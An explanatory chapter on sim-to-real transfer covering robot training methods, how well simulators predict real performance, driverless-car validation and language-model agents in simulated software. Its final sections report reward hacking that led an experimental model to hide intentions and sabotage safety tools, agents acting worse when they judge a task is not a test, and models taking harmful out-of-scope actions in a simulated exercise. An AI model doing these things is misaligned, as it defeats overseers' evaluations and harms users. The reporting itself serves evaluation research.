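1. Train a teacher in simulation. Its input includes the hidden parameters, such as the exact friction, so it can learn the best behaviour for each floor.
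2. Train a student to imitate the teacher. Its input is only what the real robot can observe, including a short history of sensor readings.

The student has to infer the hidden parameters from their effects. For example, if the wheels turned faster than the robot moved over the last half second, the floor is probably slippery. In a variant called Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), the student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of the conditions instead of the teacher's actions.

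Estimating a parameter such as friction from the robot's history works only if the parameter varied in training and affects that history before the robot needs the estimate. A robot that first meets oil while braking at a doorway detects it too late. Training a student to imitate a teacher can add another weakness. Tapping the brakes before the doorway could reveal how slippery the floor is, but the teacher is given the exact friction and never needs to do this, so the student doesn't learn to do it either.

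A simpler method gives the extra information only to the critic, which predicts returns during training. The policy uses only ordinary observations, and the critic isn't needed after training, so the robot doesn't depend on information it can't get.

### A robot hand trained entirely in simulation

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Reality Gap*, combined several of these methods to train policies for a five-finger robot hand that has 12 joints, with 120 touch sensors on each fingertip. They trained the policies in simulation using PPO and a critic given extra information, then ran them on the real hand without further training.

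Simulating touch accurately was too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers approximated it by calculating how far each simulated sensor had sunk into the object. The real hand measures motor current but not torque, so they pressed on the fingertips with different forces, recorded the current, and matched it to the simulated torque. They also randomized friction and the motors' behaviour, including backlash and the loss of torque at high speed.

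In one task, the hand had to grip objects with a commanded strength. The researchers trained this by turning the simulated hand upside down and dropping objects towards its palm. On the real hand, the contact force rose roughly in proportion to the command, and the hand could hold irregular objects that it had not trained on.

In the other task, the hand turned a cube 90 degrees at a time. Over ten trials, it averaged 25.1 successful turns in a row, ranging from 8 to 55. The table shows how policies trained without some of this information performed on the real hand.

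| Policy's observations | Average turns in a row |
|---|---|
| All | 25.1 |
| No measurement of the cube's orientation | 11.2 |
| No contact force | 13.2 |
| No touch information | 1.1 |

Touch clearly mattered a great deal. But Zhao and colleagues didn't report real trials without the current calibration or the motor randomization, so the experiment can't show how much either contributed to transfer. The best policy also relied on an orientation sensor inside the cube, which ordinary objects don't have.

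### Planning for the worst case

Domain randomization maximises average return across simulators, so a policy can do well on most of them and badly on a few. Worst-case methods instead maximise the lowest return over a set of possible environments. The designer has to choose this set. If it is too small, it can leave out the real environment, and if it is too large, the agent learns to guard against conditions that never occur.

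The robust tree search by Dam and colleagues puts this idea into the backup step of Monte Carlo tree search. It values action a in state s as

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ min_P Σ P(s′)V(s′)

R(s,a) is the lowest average reward in the designer's set. The minimum runs over every set of transition probabilities P within a distance ρ of those estimated from the simulated runs. The value of a state is then a weighted average of its actions' values:

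V(s) = (Σ_a [N(s,a)/N(s)] Q(s,a)^p)^{1/p}

As before, N is the number of visits. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a larger p gives more weight to the better actions.

Suppose a fast action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 otherwise, while a slow action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 8 or one worth 7. Ignoring rewards and discounting, ordinary search values the actions at 9 and 7.5 and chooses the fast one. Robust search instead assumes the worst case, which in this example can shift up to 0.2 of the probability from each action's better outcome to its worse one. The fast action's value then falls to 7 and the slow action's to 7.3, so robust search chooses the slow one.

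Dam and colleagues prove that the average error in the value at the top of the tree shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of simulated runs. Four times as many runs therefore halve the upper bound on the error, as in ordinary tree search. But the estimate converges to the worst-case value within the designer's set of environments. If the real environment lies outside that set, its value could be lower.

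The method was tested only on small problems. In one, a gambler who plans with overly favourable odds stakes everything on a single bet, while the robust versions make smaller bets and lose less often when the true odds are worse. In another, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. The table shows success rates when the search used a 30% chance of slipping. The last three columns use different measures of the distance between probabilities.

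| Actual chance of slipping | Ordinary search | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 18% | 55% | 58% |
| 30% | 10% | 12% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 20% |

Two of the robust versions did much better than ordinary search even when the probability used for planning was exactly right, so protection against model error can't fully explain their advantage. Ordinary search succeeded only 10% of the time with the correct model, which makes it a weak baseline. The third version, which used total variation distance, hardly helped, so the choice of distance matters.

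### Why randomization does not guarantee safety

Engineers often set a separate limit on harm, such as at most 5 collisions per 100 trips. With randomization, training normally applies this limit to the average over all the simulators. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of floor, and a policy has a 1% collision rate on nine of them and a 30% rate on the tenth. The average is 3.9%, so the policy meets the limit. But if the warehouse has the tenth kind of floor, the robot collides on 30% of its trips.

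SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a penalty where the simulators disagree. In *SPiDR*, Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues (2025) replace the ordinary cost c of an action, such as 1 for a collision, with

c(s,a) + λv(s,a)

To calculate v, the program takes the same action from the same state in several randomized simulators. It then measures the variance of each part of the predicted next state and adds these variances. The penalty is small on a straight aisle, where the simulated robots end up in nearly the same place, and large when they brake hard and their positions differ. The constant λ sets how cautious the policy becomes. The rest of the training stays the same. In simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the policies within the limit.

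The researchers tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five real trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten. On both, policies trained with plain randomization kept to the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limit in both simulation and reality. The race car also performed its task better with SPiDR, because the faster policies from plain randomization often overshot the target. With an existing robust method called RAMU, the Go1 followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, though RAMU ran with its default settings. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling.

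SPiDR also has a proof of safety, but the proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the harm that the simulators' errors could cause, and nobody can check this from simulation alone. If all the simulators omit the same mechanism, they can agree and still be wrong, and v is then close to zero. The penalty may still help by luck. In a simulated car test where the training simulator left out some relevant effects, SPiDR was the only method that As and colleagues found to stay within the limit, presumably because the omitted effects mattered most in manoeuvres where the simulators already disagreed.

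### Learning how to explore, then training on the real robot

The methods so far try to produce a finished policy in simulation, using real data, if at all, only to fit the simulator. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the simulator for an easier task. Pushing a puck to an exact spot depends on the puck's friction, so a policy trained with the wrong friction will miss. Touching the puck and pushing it in various directions takes much less precision, and a policy can learn this in a poor simulator.

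One method trains a set of exploratory policies in simulation, then runs them on the real robot with some random actions added. A standard learning algorithm trains the final policy on the resulting data, which cover many different pushes. In a test with a real Franka robot arm, this method solved the puck task in all six trials, while direct transfer from simulation failed in all six. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test covered only one task.

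Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that the exploratory policies have an advantage, assuming that the real and simulated transition probabilities differ by at most ε_sim at every step. Direct transfer can't efficiently find a policy whose loss is much smaller than this error allows, and adding only random exploration on the real robot can take an exponential number of attempts. With the exploratory policies, the number of attempts grows only polynomially.

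This result holds only if a limited number of features describe the transitions in both environments and some policy in the simulator can reach every direction in its feature space. The simulator must also be accurate enough for the exploration to carry over. The main practical drawback is that the robot has to learn in the real world, where its mistakes can cause damage. In the warehouse, engineers would probably have to clear the aisles first.

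### A brake delay that the simulator lacks

The methods differ most when the designer has left something out of the simulator, as in the earlier example where the real brake responds 0.2 seconds late but the simulated one has no delay. The table compares this omission with an ordinary error in the friction coefficient.

| Method | Wrong friction | Missing delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting parameters | Corrects it if the tests reveal friction | Distorts the friction to compensate |
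| Learned correction | Corrects it near the data | Corrects it if the model receives past commands |
| Randomization | Covers it if the range is wide enough | Helps only if it makes the policy cautious enough |
| Teacher–student training | Adapts to it if friction varied in training | Gives no practice with delays |
| Worst-case planning | Protects against it within the chosen set | Protects against it only if its effects fall within the set |
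| SPiDR's penalty | Adds caution where friction matters | Adds caution only where the simulators disagree anyway |
| Training on the real robot | Learns from its effects | Learns from its effects if the policy receives past commands |

Training on a wide range of friction can make a robot cautious enough to cope with a mechanism the simulator lacks, such as the delay. The robot trained on friction from 0.1 to 1.0 approaches the doorway at 0.99 metres per second. The delay adds 20 centimetres to its stopping distance, for a total of 28, and it still stops in time. The robot trained on the more accurate range of 0.5 to 0.7 needs 86 centimetres and hits the doorway. This is one reason wide randomization may be more useful when the simulator lacks a mechanism than it was in the pendulum study. However, the cautious robot stops in time only by accident, and it would hit the doorway if the delay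 were long enough.

None of these methods can supply the missing delay from simulation alone. A model can learn it from real data, but only if the model can represent a delay. A correction based only on the present state and command can't, because the brake is still responding to a command from 0.2 seconds earlier. The motor models Liu describes could learn the delay because they use a history of commands and states. An engineer who notices the delay in the robot's logs can also add it directly to the simulator. It then becomes another parameter to measure or randomize, as backlash did when Zhao and colleagues added it to their simulated hand.

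## How well simulated tests predict real performance

Adding the brake delay makes the warehouse simulator more accurate, but the engineer still has to decide how far to trust its test results. The engineer needs simulated scores that match the real ones to judge whether the robot is safe enough to deploy, but only needs the simulator to rank two policies correctly to choose between them. Suppose three policies deliver 80%, 60% and 40% of their bins in reality but 50%, 30% and 10% in simulation. The simulator ranks them correctly even though every score is 30 points too low.

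### Correlation and ranking errors

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed a measure called the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). Researchers score several policies in both the simulator and the real environment, then calculate the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

SRCC = Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² × Σ(r_i − r̄)²)

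Here s_i and r_i are policy i's simulated and real scores, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, as in the example above, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Kadian and colleagues argue that a simulator with a low SRCC is a poor guide for development even if its policies work well on the robot, because researchers can't tell which changes will help without testing each one on the robot.

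Simulated and real scores can correlate strongly even when the best policy in simulation is not the best in reality. If three policies score 80%, 75% and 20% in reality but 70%, 74% and 15% in simulation, the correlation is 0.99, but the second policy ranks first in simulation. Many studies therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which *SimFoundry* (2026) describes as a penalty for ranking errors that grows with the real difference between the misranked policies. MMRV is calculated by finding the largest real difference between each policy and any policy misranked relative to it, then averaging these differences across all policies. In this example, the largest difference is 5 points for each of the first two policies and 0 for the third, so the MMRV is 3.3 points, or 0.033.

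### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation policies on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach given coordinates in a room with cardboard obstacles. They scanned the room in 3D to make a simulated copy. Each policy drove five routes three times in each of three layouts, for 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

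With the simulator settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was 0.60 for a score that also rewards short paths, but the simulator still misranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies.

Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, and the policies learned to use this to get around obstacles. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so sliding around a corner could count as a shorter path through the wall. The real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact.

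Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning off both sliding and movement error worked best. Without any change to the policies, this raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the path score, and cut the misranked pairs from nine to five. However, the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room, so the correlation for new policies could well be lower. There is a good physical reason to turn sliding off, but less reason to remove movement error, since real robots have it. The researchers suggest that their model of this error may not have matched reality.

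### When a simpler simulator works better

More detailed physics doesn't always produce better policies. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) compared navigation policies for legged robots trained in two kinds of simulation. The detailed kind calculated joint torques and contact forces 240 times a second. The simple kind had no leg physics and moved the robot directly to where its commanded velocity would take it. On a real Spot robot, the policies from simple simulation reached the goal in all 15 runs. The policies trained with detailed physics succeeded in 40% of runs if they came from the Habitat simulator and 67% if they came from iGibson.

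One reason was that simple simulation ran faster. In a comparison on another simulated robot, it produced ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The policies trained in detailed simulation had also adapted to the simulated legs, which could become unstable at high speed, so they kept the real robot at low speeds even though it was stable at higher ones.

Anyone choosing between the Habitat and iGibson policies by their simulated scores would have picked the one that did worse in reality. The Habitat policy succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 40% in reality, while the iGibson policy succeeded 20% of the time in simulation and 67% in reality.

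The simple simulator worked because Spot comes with its own walking controller, so the policy only had to choose a direction and speed. Truong and colleagues say learning to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, still requires a simulator with detailed physics.

### Reconstructed scenes and world models

Recent studies have mostly tested robot arms controlled by general-purpose policies that follow written instructions. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built simulated copies of real scenes from videos a few minutes long. It compared four policies in six scenes, with 20 real runs per policy in each. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. LIBERO, the hand-built set of simulated tasks, predicted real performance much less well. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, though their real performance ranged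 from poor to good.

The reconstructed scenes did not predict real performance well until Jain and colleagues gave each policy a little extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, to adapt it to simulated images. The correlation was too low to rank the policies without this training, and it fell again with too much of it. The policy tested in simulation is therefore a slightly altered version of the original.

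The quality of the simulated objects may also affect how well simulated tests predict real performance. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) built two simulated versions of one robot's workspace and ran two policies on five tasks in each. The first version used objects of measured size, with mass and friction estimated for each one. The second followed a common open-source recipe, in which the collision shapes filled in the hollows of bowls and mugs. The average error in predicting real scores was 7.0 percentage points with the first version and 17.5 with the second. The researchers work for Kaedim, the company whose reconstruction method did better, but an outside evaluator ran and graded the real trials.

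World models generate the robot's camera images directly, so they need no hand-built objects or physics. An open world model that Jain and colleagues tried often generated false outcomes when the robot touched something, and it clearly misranked the policies. More recent world models have done much better. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies' results in its world model with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies on 90 matched sessions each.

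The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each correlation. These intervals are rough because the calculation treats the points as independent draws from a normal distribution.

| Study | Points compared | Real evidence | Correlation | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 4 policies per scene | 480 runs | 0.90 on average | −0.45 to 1.00 for one scene |
| Verma and colleagues, better version | 10 policy–task pairs | 200 runs | 0.90 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
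| Verma and colleagues, open-source recipe | 10 policy–task pairs | the same 200 runs | 0.51 | −0.18 to 0.86 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 policies | RoboArena leaderboard | 0.989 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies | 540 policy sessions | 0.983 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

With only four policies, even a correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence. Jain and colleagues' result is more convincing because it held in all six scenes, not just one, though they used the same four policies each time. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that ten data points are too few to show that their two correlations really differ, although the difference in score error is statistically significant.

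The choice of points also affects the correlation. A set that runs from very weak to very strong policies gives a high value even if the simulator can't separate two good ones, which is the comparison developers usually need. Mixing tasks or conditions can have a similar effect, because a hard task tends to lower scores in both simulation and reality. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies, but its points also cover several difficulty levels.

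The world-model test in *RoboWorld* was also harder than the one in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. In *RoboWorld*, the policy chose each action after seeing the latest generated image, so an error in one image could affect everything that followed. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model received the policy's sequence of actions and only had to predict the outcome. That test gives less evidence about a policy that has never run on the robot.

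### Good rankings with wrong scores

Simulators that rank policies well often score them too high or too low. *DREAM* (2026) ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. A random ordering of three policies would also be correct one time in six. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), correlations were strong but simulated scores were slightly too high. The tests used starting positions from the same distribution as the world model's training data, which should make prediction easier.

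The largest of these studies, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), used more than 1,600 real trials to check a world model's predictions for eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The model ranked the versions accurately but again predicted success rates that were too low. The team also edited the starting images to change the background, add soft toys or replace the object to be moved, then recreated these scenes in reality. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. The model correctly predicted that a new object would lower success the most. It also showed why, with the policy going for a familiar banana when told to pick up a pink brush.

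Some of the error in these scores may come from the judge. People scored the Gemini Robotics videos, but language models scored those in *RoboWorld* and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the best of 13 automatic judges of robot manipulation had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. A judge that is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures would give a policy with a true success rate of 80% a score of 66%, and one with a true rate of 60% a score of 55%. The difference between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 11, but the ranking stays the same and the correlation barely changes.

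Simulated and real scores can also be similar for reasons other than an accurate simulation. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) had a Spot robot search a university building for objects. It succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5%, compared with 53.9% in published simulations. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 34% to 57%, so the gap may be due to chance. But the simulations used homes, different objects and other detection settings, and the 8.4-point gap doesn't show these differences or how the real robot failed. The robot found large objects 75% of the time but never found the microwave, the projector or the whiteboard marker. Twice, an operator had to stop it from walking into a glass wall that it hadn't detected.

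### What a run without failures proves

For safety, the engineer usually wants an upper limit on the failure rate. If a policy fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n successful runs with no failures, the engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This rule gives the earlier figure of 3,000 deliveries for a limit of one in a thousand. If one of the n runs fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

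Real-world tests usually include too few trials to set a tight upper limit on an agent's failure rate. In robotics, where 20 trials is typical, a robot that succeeds in all 20 could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

Engineers can run as many simulated trials as they like, but the resulting upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the mix of situations in the simulator. Suppose a warehouse robot completes 3 million simulated deliveries without a collision, which gives an upper limit of one collision per million simulated deliveries. If 2% of real trips cross a wet floor that the simulator lacks, and the robot crashes on 5% of those trips, its real collision rate is at least one in a thousand. Another 3 million collision-free simulated deliveries would halve the limit without changing the real rate.

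### Combining real and simulated trials

A few real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, a standard statistical method. It needs n pairs, each consisting of a real result F and a simulated result G for the same situation, plus k further simulated results G′. The estimate of the real average is

average of (F − βG) over the pairs + β × average of G′

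where β sets how much weight the simulator gets. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of the paired situations in reality and 90% in simulation, but in only 86% of a much larger simulated set. The paired situations were evidently a little easier than usual. With β = 0.8, the estimate is 0.80 − 0.72 + 0.688 = 0.768, or 76.8%. It doesn't matter that the simulator is 10 points too optimistic, because its bias cancels out. The extra situations do have to come from the same distribution as the paired ones.

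With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. Real trials alone give Var(F)/n. When k is much larger than n, the variance therefore falls to 1 − ρ² of its former size. If ρ is 0.9, the engineer needs about a fifth as many real trials for the same precision (19%). If ρ is 0.5, three quarters are still necessary. The extra simulated runs have to be plentiful, because with k equal to n, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance only to 60%.

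This ρ measures how well the simulator predicts one policy's result in each particular situation, unlike the correlation between policies in the table above. Predicting individual results is much harder. A simulator may correctly predict that a policy drops 20% of objects without predicting which ones.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured this correlation for robot arms picking up about 120 different objects. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72, and adding simulation saved just over 25% of the real trials, compared with the 52% the formula would allow. For another, the correlation was 0.59, and the saving was just over 20%, compared with 35%. The method saves less than the formula would allow partly because it guarantees its error rate even for small samples, and partly because it gives the simulator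 full weight instead of choosing the best β.

The correlation of 0.59 came from tests with four starting positions, one of them hard both in simulation and in reality. When the researchers left out that position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. The simulator had predicted little beyond the difficulty of that one position.

Pairing helps least with rare failures. If none of the real trials fails, F is the same in every trial and the engineer can't estimate ρ. Luo and colleagues say that their method is one part of validation, and that developers must also measure rare, extreme outcomes and test known kinds of failure. For those, developers still depend on searches such as adaptive stress testing.

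### Driverless cars

Self-driving car companies have the money and the cars to collect millions of miles of real testing, but deaths are so rare that the 3/n rule still requires a great deal of driving. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Developers also change the software during testing, so the early miles may provide little evidence about the current version.

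Companies can estimate real-world performance more precisely from the same number of real miles by replaying those miles in simulation. In log-replay simulation, as Luo and colleagues describe it, developers record a real drive and then run the driving software in a simulated copy of the same situation. This produces the pairs of real and simulated results that Luo and colleagues' method needs. In one of their driving examples, 138 pairs gave as precise an estimate as 807 real samples alone, which requires a correlation of about 0.9 between the real and simulated results.

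In 2021, researchers at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, simulated 72 real fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. When Waymo's software replaced the driver who had started the crash, the simulated car avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model that generates camera and laser-scanner data for events too rare to record on the road, such as a tornado. Nobody has a set of real drives through tornadoes to compare with the simulated ones, so confidence in these simulations has to rest on how well the model does in ordinary traffic.

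Waymo's road record is more direct evidence of its cars' safety. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Because such crashes are rare, the true reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 99%, and the mileage was far too low to compare deaths. The record is evidence that the cars are safe on those roads, but it doesn't validate the simulator. To do that, Waymo would have to publish a predicted crash rate before deployment and then compare it with the actual rate.

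Crash rates also miss faults that have not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. No injuries had been reported, so injury statistics would not have shown the fault.

European regulators accept simulated tests as part of the evidence for approving a driverless vehicle, but the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 lists five properties to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the right training and procedures, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The last property matters because a simulator that closely matches test drives on dry motorways may still predict performance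 on snowy streets poorly. If the vehicle will drive in snow, the manufacturer needs evidence for those conditions too.

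## Language-model agents in simulated software environments

A language-model agent uses a language model to carry out tasks with software, such as browsing websites, editing code or looking up customers' orders. Its simulator can run the same programs as the real environment and doesn't have to model friction or motors. But agents that do well in simulated software can still fail with real users and services. A mistake in setting up the simulator can also let an agent act on the real world during a test.

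### How the training works

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle returns. Its developers copy the order database, write tools such as "look up order" and "issue refund", and set a task in which a customer wants to return some shoes. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model receives its instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's first message.
2. It writes either a reply or a tool call, which names a tool and gives a value for each of its parameters, such as the order number.
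3. The environment runs the tool and returns the result as text. If the agent wrote a reply, a second language model playing the customer answers it.
4. When the conversation ends, a program checks the result. It might give a reward of 1 if the database shows the right refund and 0 if it doesn't.
5. After several attempts at the same task, the learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely.

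Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, adjusts the model according to how each attempt's reward compares with the average for that task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

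Other agents train on mock websites or in code repositories, where the environment usually checks their work by running the software's own tests. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the files or database, so an agent can delete everything without harming anyone.

### What differs in the real shop

Liu and colleagues sort the differences between simulated and real software into the same four channels as for robots. For the returns agent, they might look like this:

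| Channel | Simulated shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Customers write clear English | Customers make typos, use other languages or speak through faulty transcription |
| Action | A few distinct tools | Many overlapping tools, some badly described |
| Transition | Every tool responds at once | Tools time out or return partial results |
| Reward | Only the right refund counts | Time and the cost of each call count too |

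They propose tests that change one channel at a time. A tester could make the first tool call fail temporarily to see whether the agent retries, or add a second tool with the same name but an empty description. Training under such changes would be a form of domain randomization. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't test how well this works. It also lists redundant tools under both the action and reward channels, so an agent's score for each channel depends partly on how the tester classifies the changes.

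### Right tool, wrong language

Liu and colleagues illustrate an observation gap with results from *Lost in Execution*, a 2026 study of agents that received requests in several languages. The agents' tools required values in a fixed form, typically English. The table shows the agents' error rates.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
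| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% on English requests to 28.5% on Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but entered a parameter value in the user's language. For example, if a customer asks in Chinese for delivery to Beijing, the agent might call the delivery tool with the city as 北京, and the tool would find no match because it stores city names in English.

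Training in English doesn't teach an agent to follow the tool's convention instead of copying the customer's word. If the customer writes "Beijing" and the tool expects "Beijing", both produce the same call and earn the same reward. The coin's fixed position in CoinRun caused the same problem.

Poor knowledge of Chinese is unlikely to be the main cause, since error rates rose the most for DeepSeek and Qwen, which come from Chinese developers. All five models also made fewer errors in Igbo, a Nigerian language with far less text online, than in Chinese or Hindi. Perhaps the models translated Igbo words into English more often instead of copying them, but the error rates alone can't confirm this.

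A model's error rate in English was a poor predictor of its error rate in Chinese. Granite had the lowest error rate in English but made errors on 40.5% of Chinese requests, while GPT-5 had the second-highest error rate in English and the lowest in Chinese. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so current error rates may be lower.

Translating every value into English would create new errors, because some tools require the user's own language. For example, a reminder for a Chinese speaker should be in Chinese. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studies this case with a training reward that checks both the structure of a call and whether its values match the user's language. An agent trained only on that reward might copy 北京 into the delivery tool even more often. To handle both tools, the agent has to learn which language each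 one requires.

The language of the tool descriptions also affects agents' performance. In *SEATauBench* (2026), agents succeeded on their first attempt 68% of the time when all the descriptions were in English, and 55% of the time when some were in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese. The largest drop came with the first added language, and adding more made little difference.

### Simulated users and real people

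Training a customer-service agent takes many conversations, so developers usually have a language model play the customer. τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, works this way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably than people did.

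If every simulated customer gives the order number in the first message, an agent that handles returns can earn full reward without learning to ask for the number. Training may also favour replies that work only on the model playing the customer, just as robot policies exploit errors in simulated physics.

Simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulation overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Such errors can cancel out in an overall score. Suppose an agent's simulated success rate is 80% on moderate tasks and 30% on hard ones, while its real rates are 70% and 40%. With equal numbers of each kind of task, both averages are 55%.

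The agents' success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Simulated users were the least reliable stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so developers who test only in simulation may not notice that an agent serves these customers badly.

Developers could correct a simulated score by running a small set of tasks with people and again with simulated users, then applying the control-variates method that *Sim2Val* used for driving. The correction would be valid only for customers similar to the people in the sample.

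### Passing the check without doing the task

Automatic checks for software can be as incomplete as those for robots. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to repair a program that calculates refund deadlines, and the check tests only five dates. The agent can pass by writing the five expected answers into the program, which leaves it wrong for other dates.

Reward hacking is earning a reward without doing the intended task. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment on it, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers trained an experimental model in real coding environments from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed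 it to do so. The researchers had deliberately given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, but it does suggest that training with a faulty check can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the task being checked.

A check can also miss damage outside the part of the environment it inspects. If the returns agent issues the right refund but cancels another order, a check that looks only at the refund will still pass it. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, measures unwanted changes as well as completed tasks. In this test, agents made more unwanted changes in messaging and command-line tasks than in calendar and document tasks.

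### When an agent recognizes a test

Language models are trained on text about software tests, and clues such as a fictional company name can lead them to classify a task as a test. If an agent then acts differently, the test results don't reflect its behaviour in real use. Suppose an agent misuses customer data on 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and on 10% of all others. If it recognizes 90% of tests and never mistakes real work for a test, its measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, while its rate in real use is 10%. More tests of the same kind would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

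An agent can also behave worse because it judges that it is in a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a simulated cybersecurity exercise modelled on a real incident. The only way to complete the task was to go outside its stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They may therefore do so less often in the real world.

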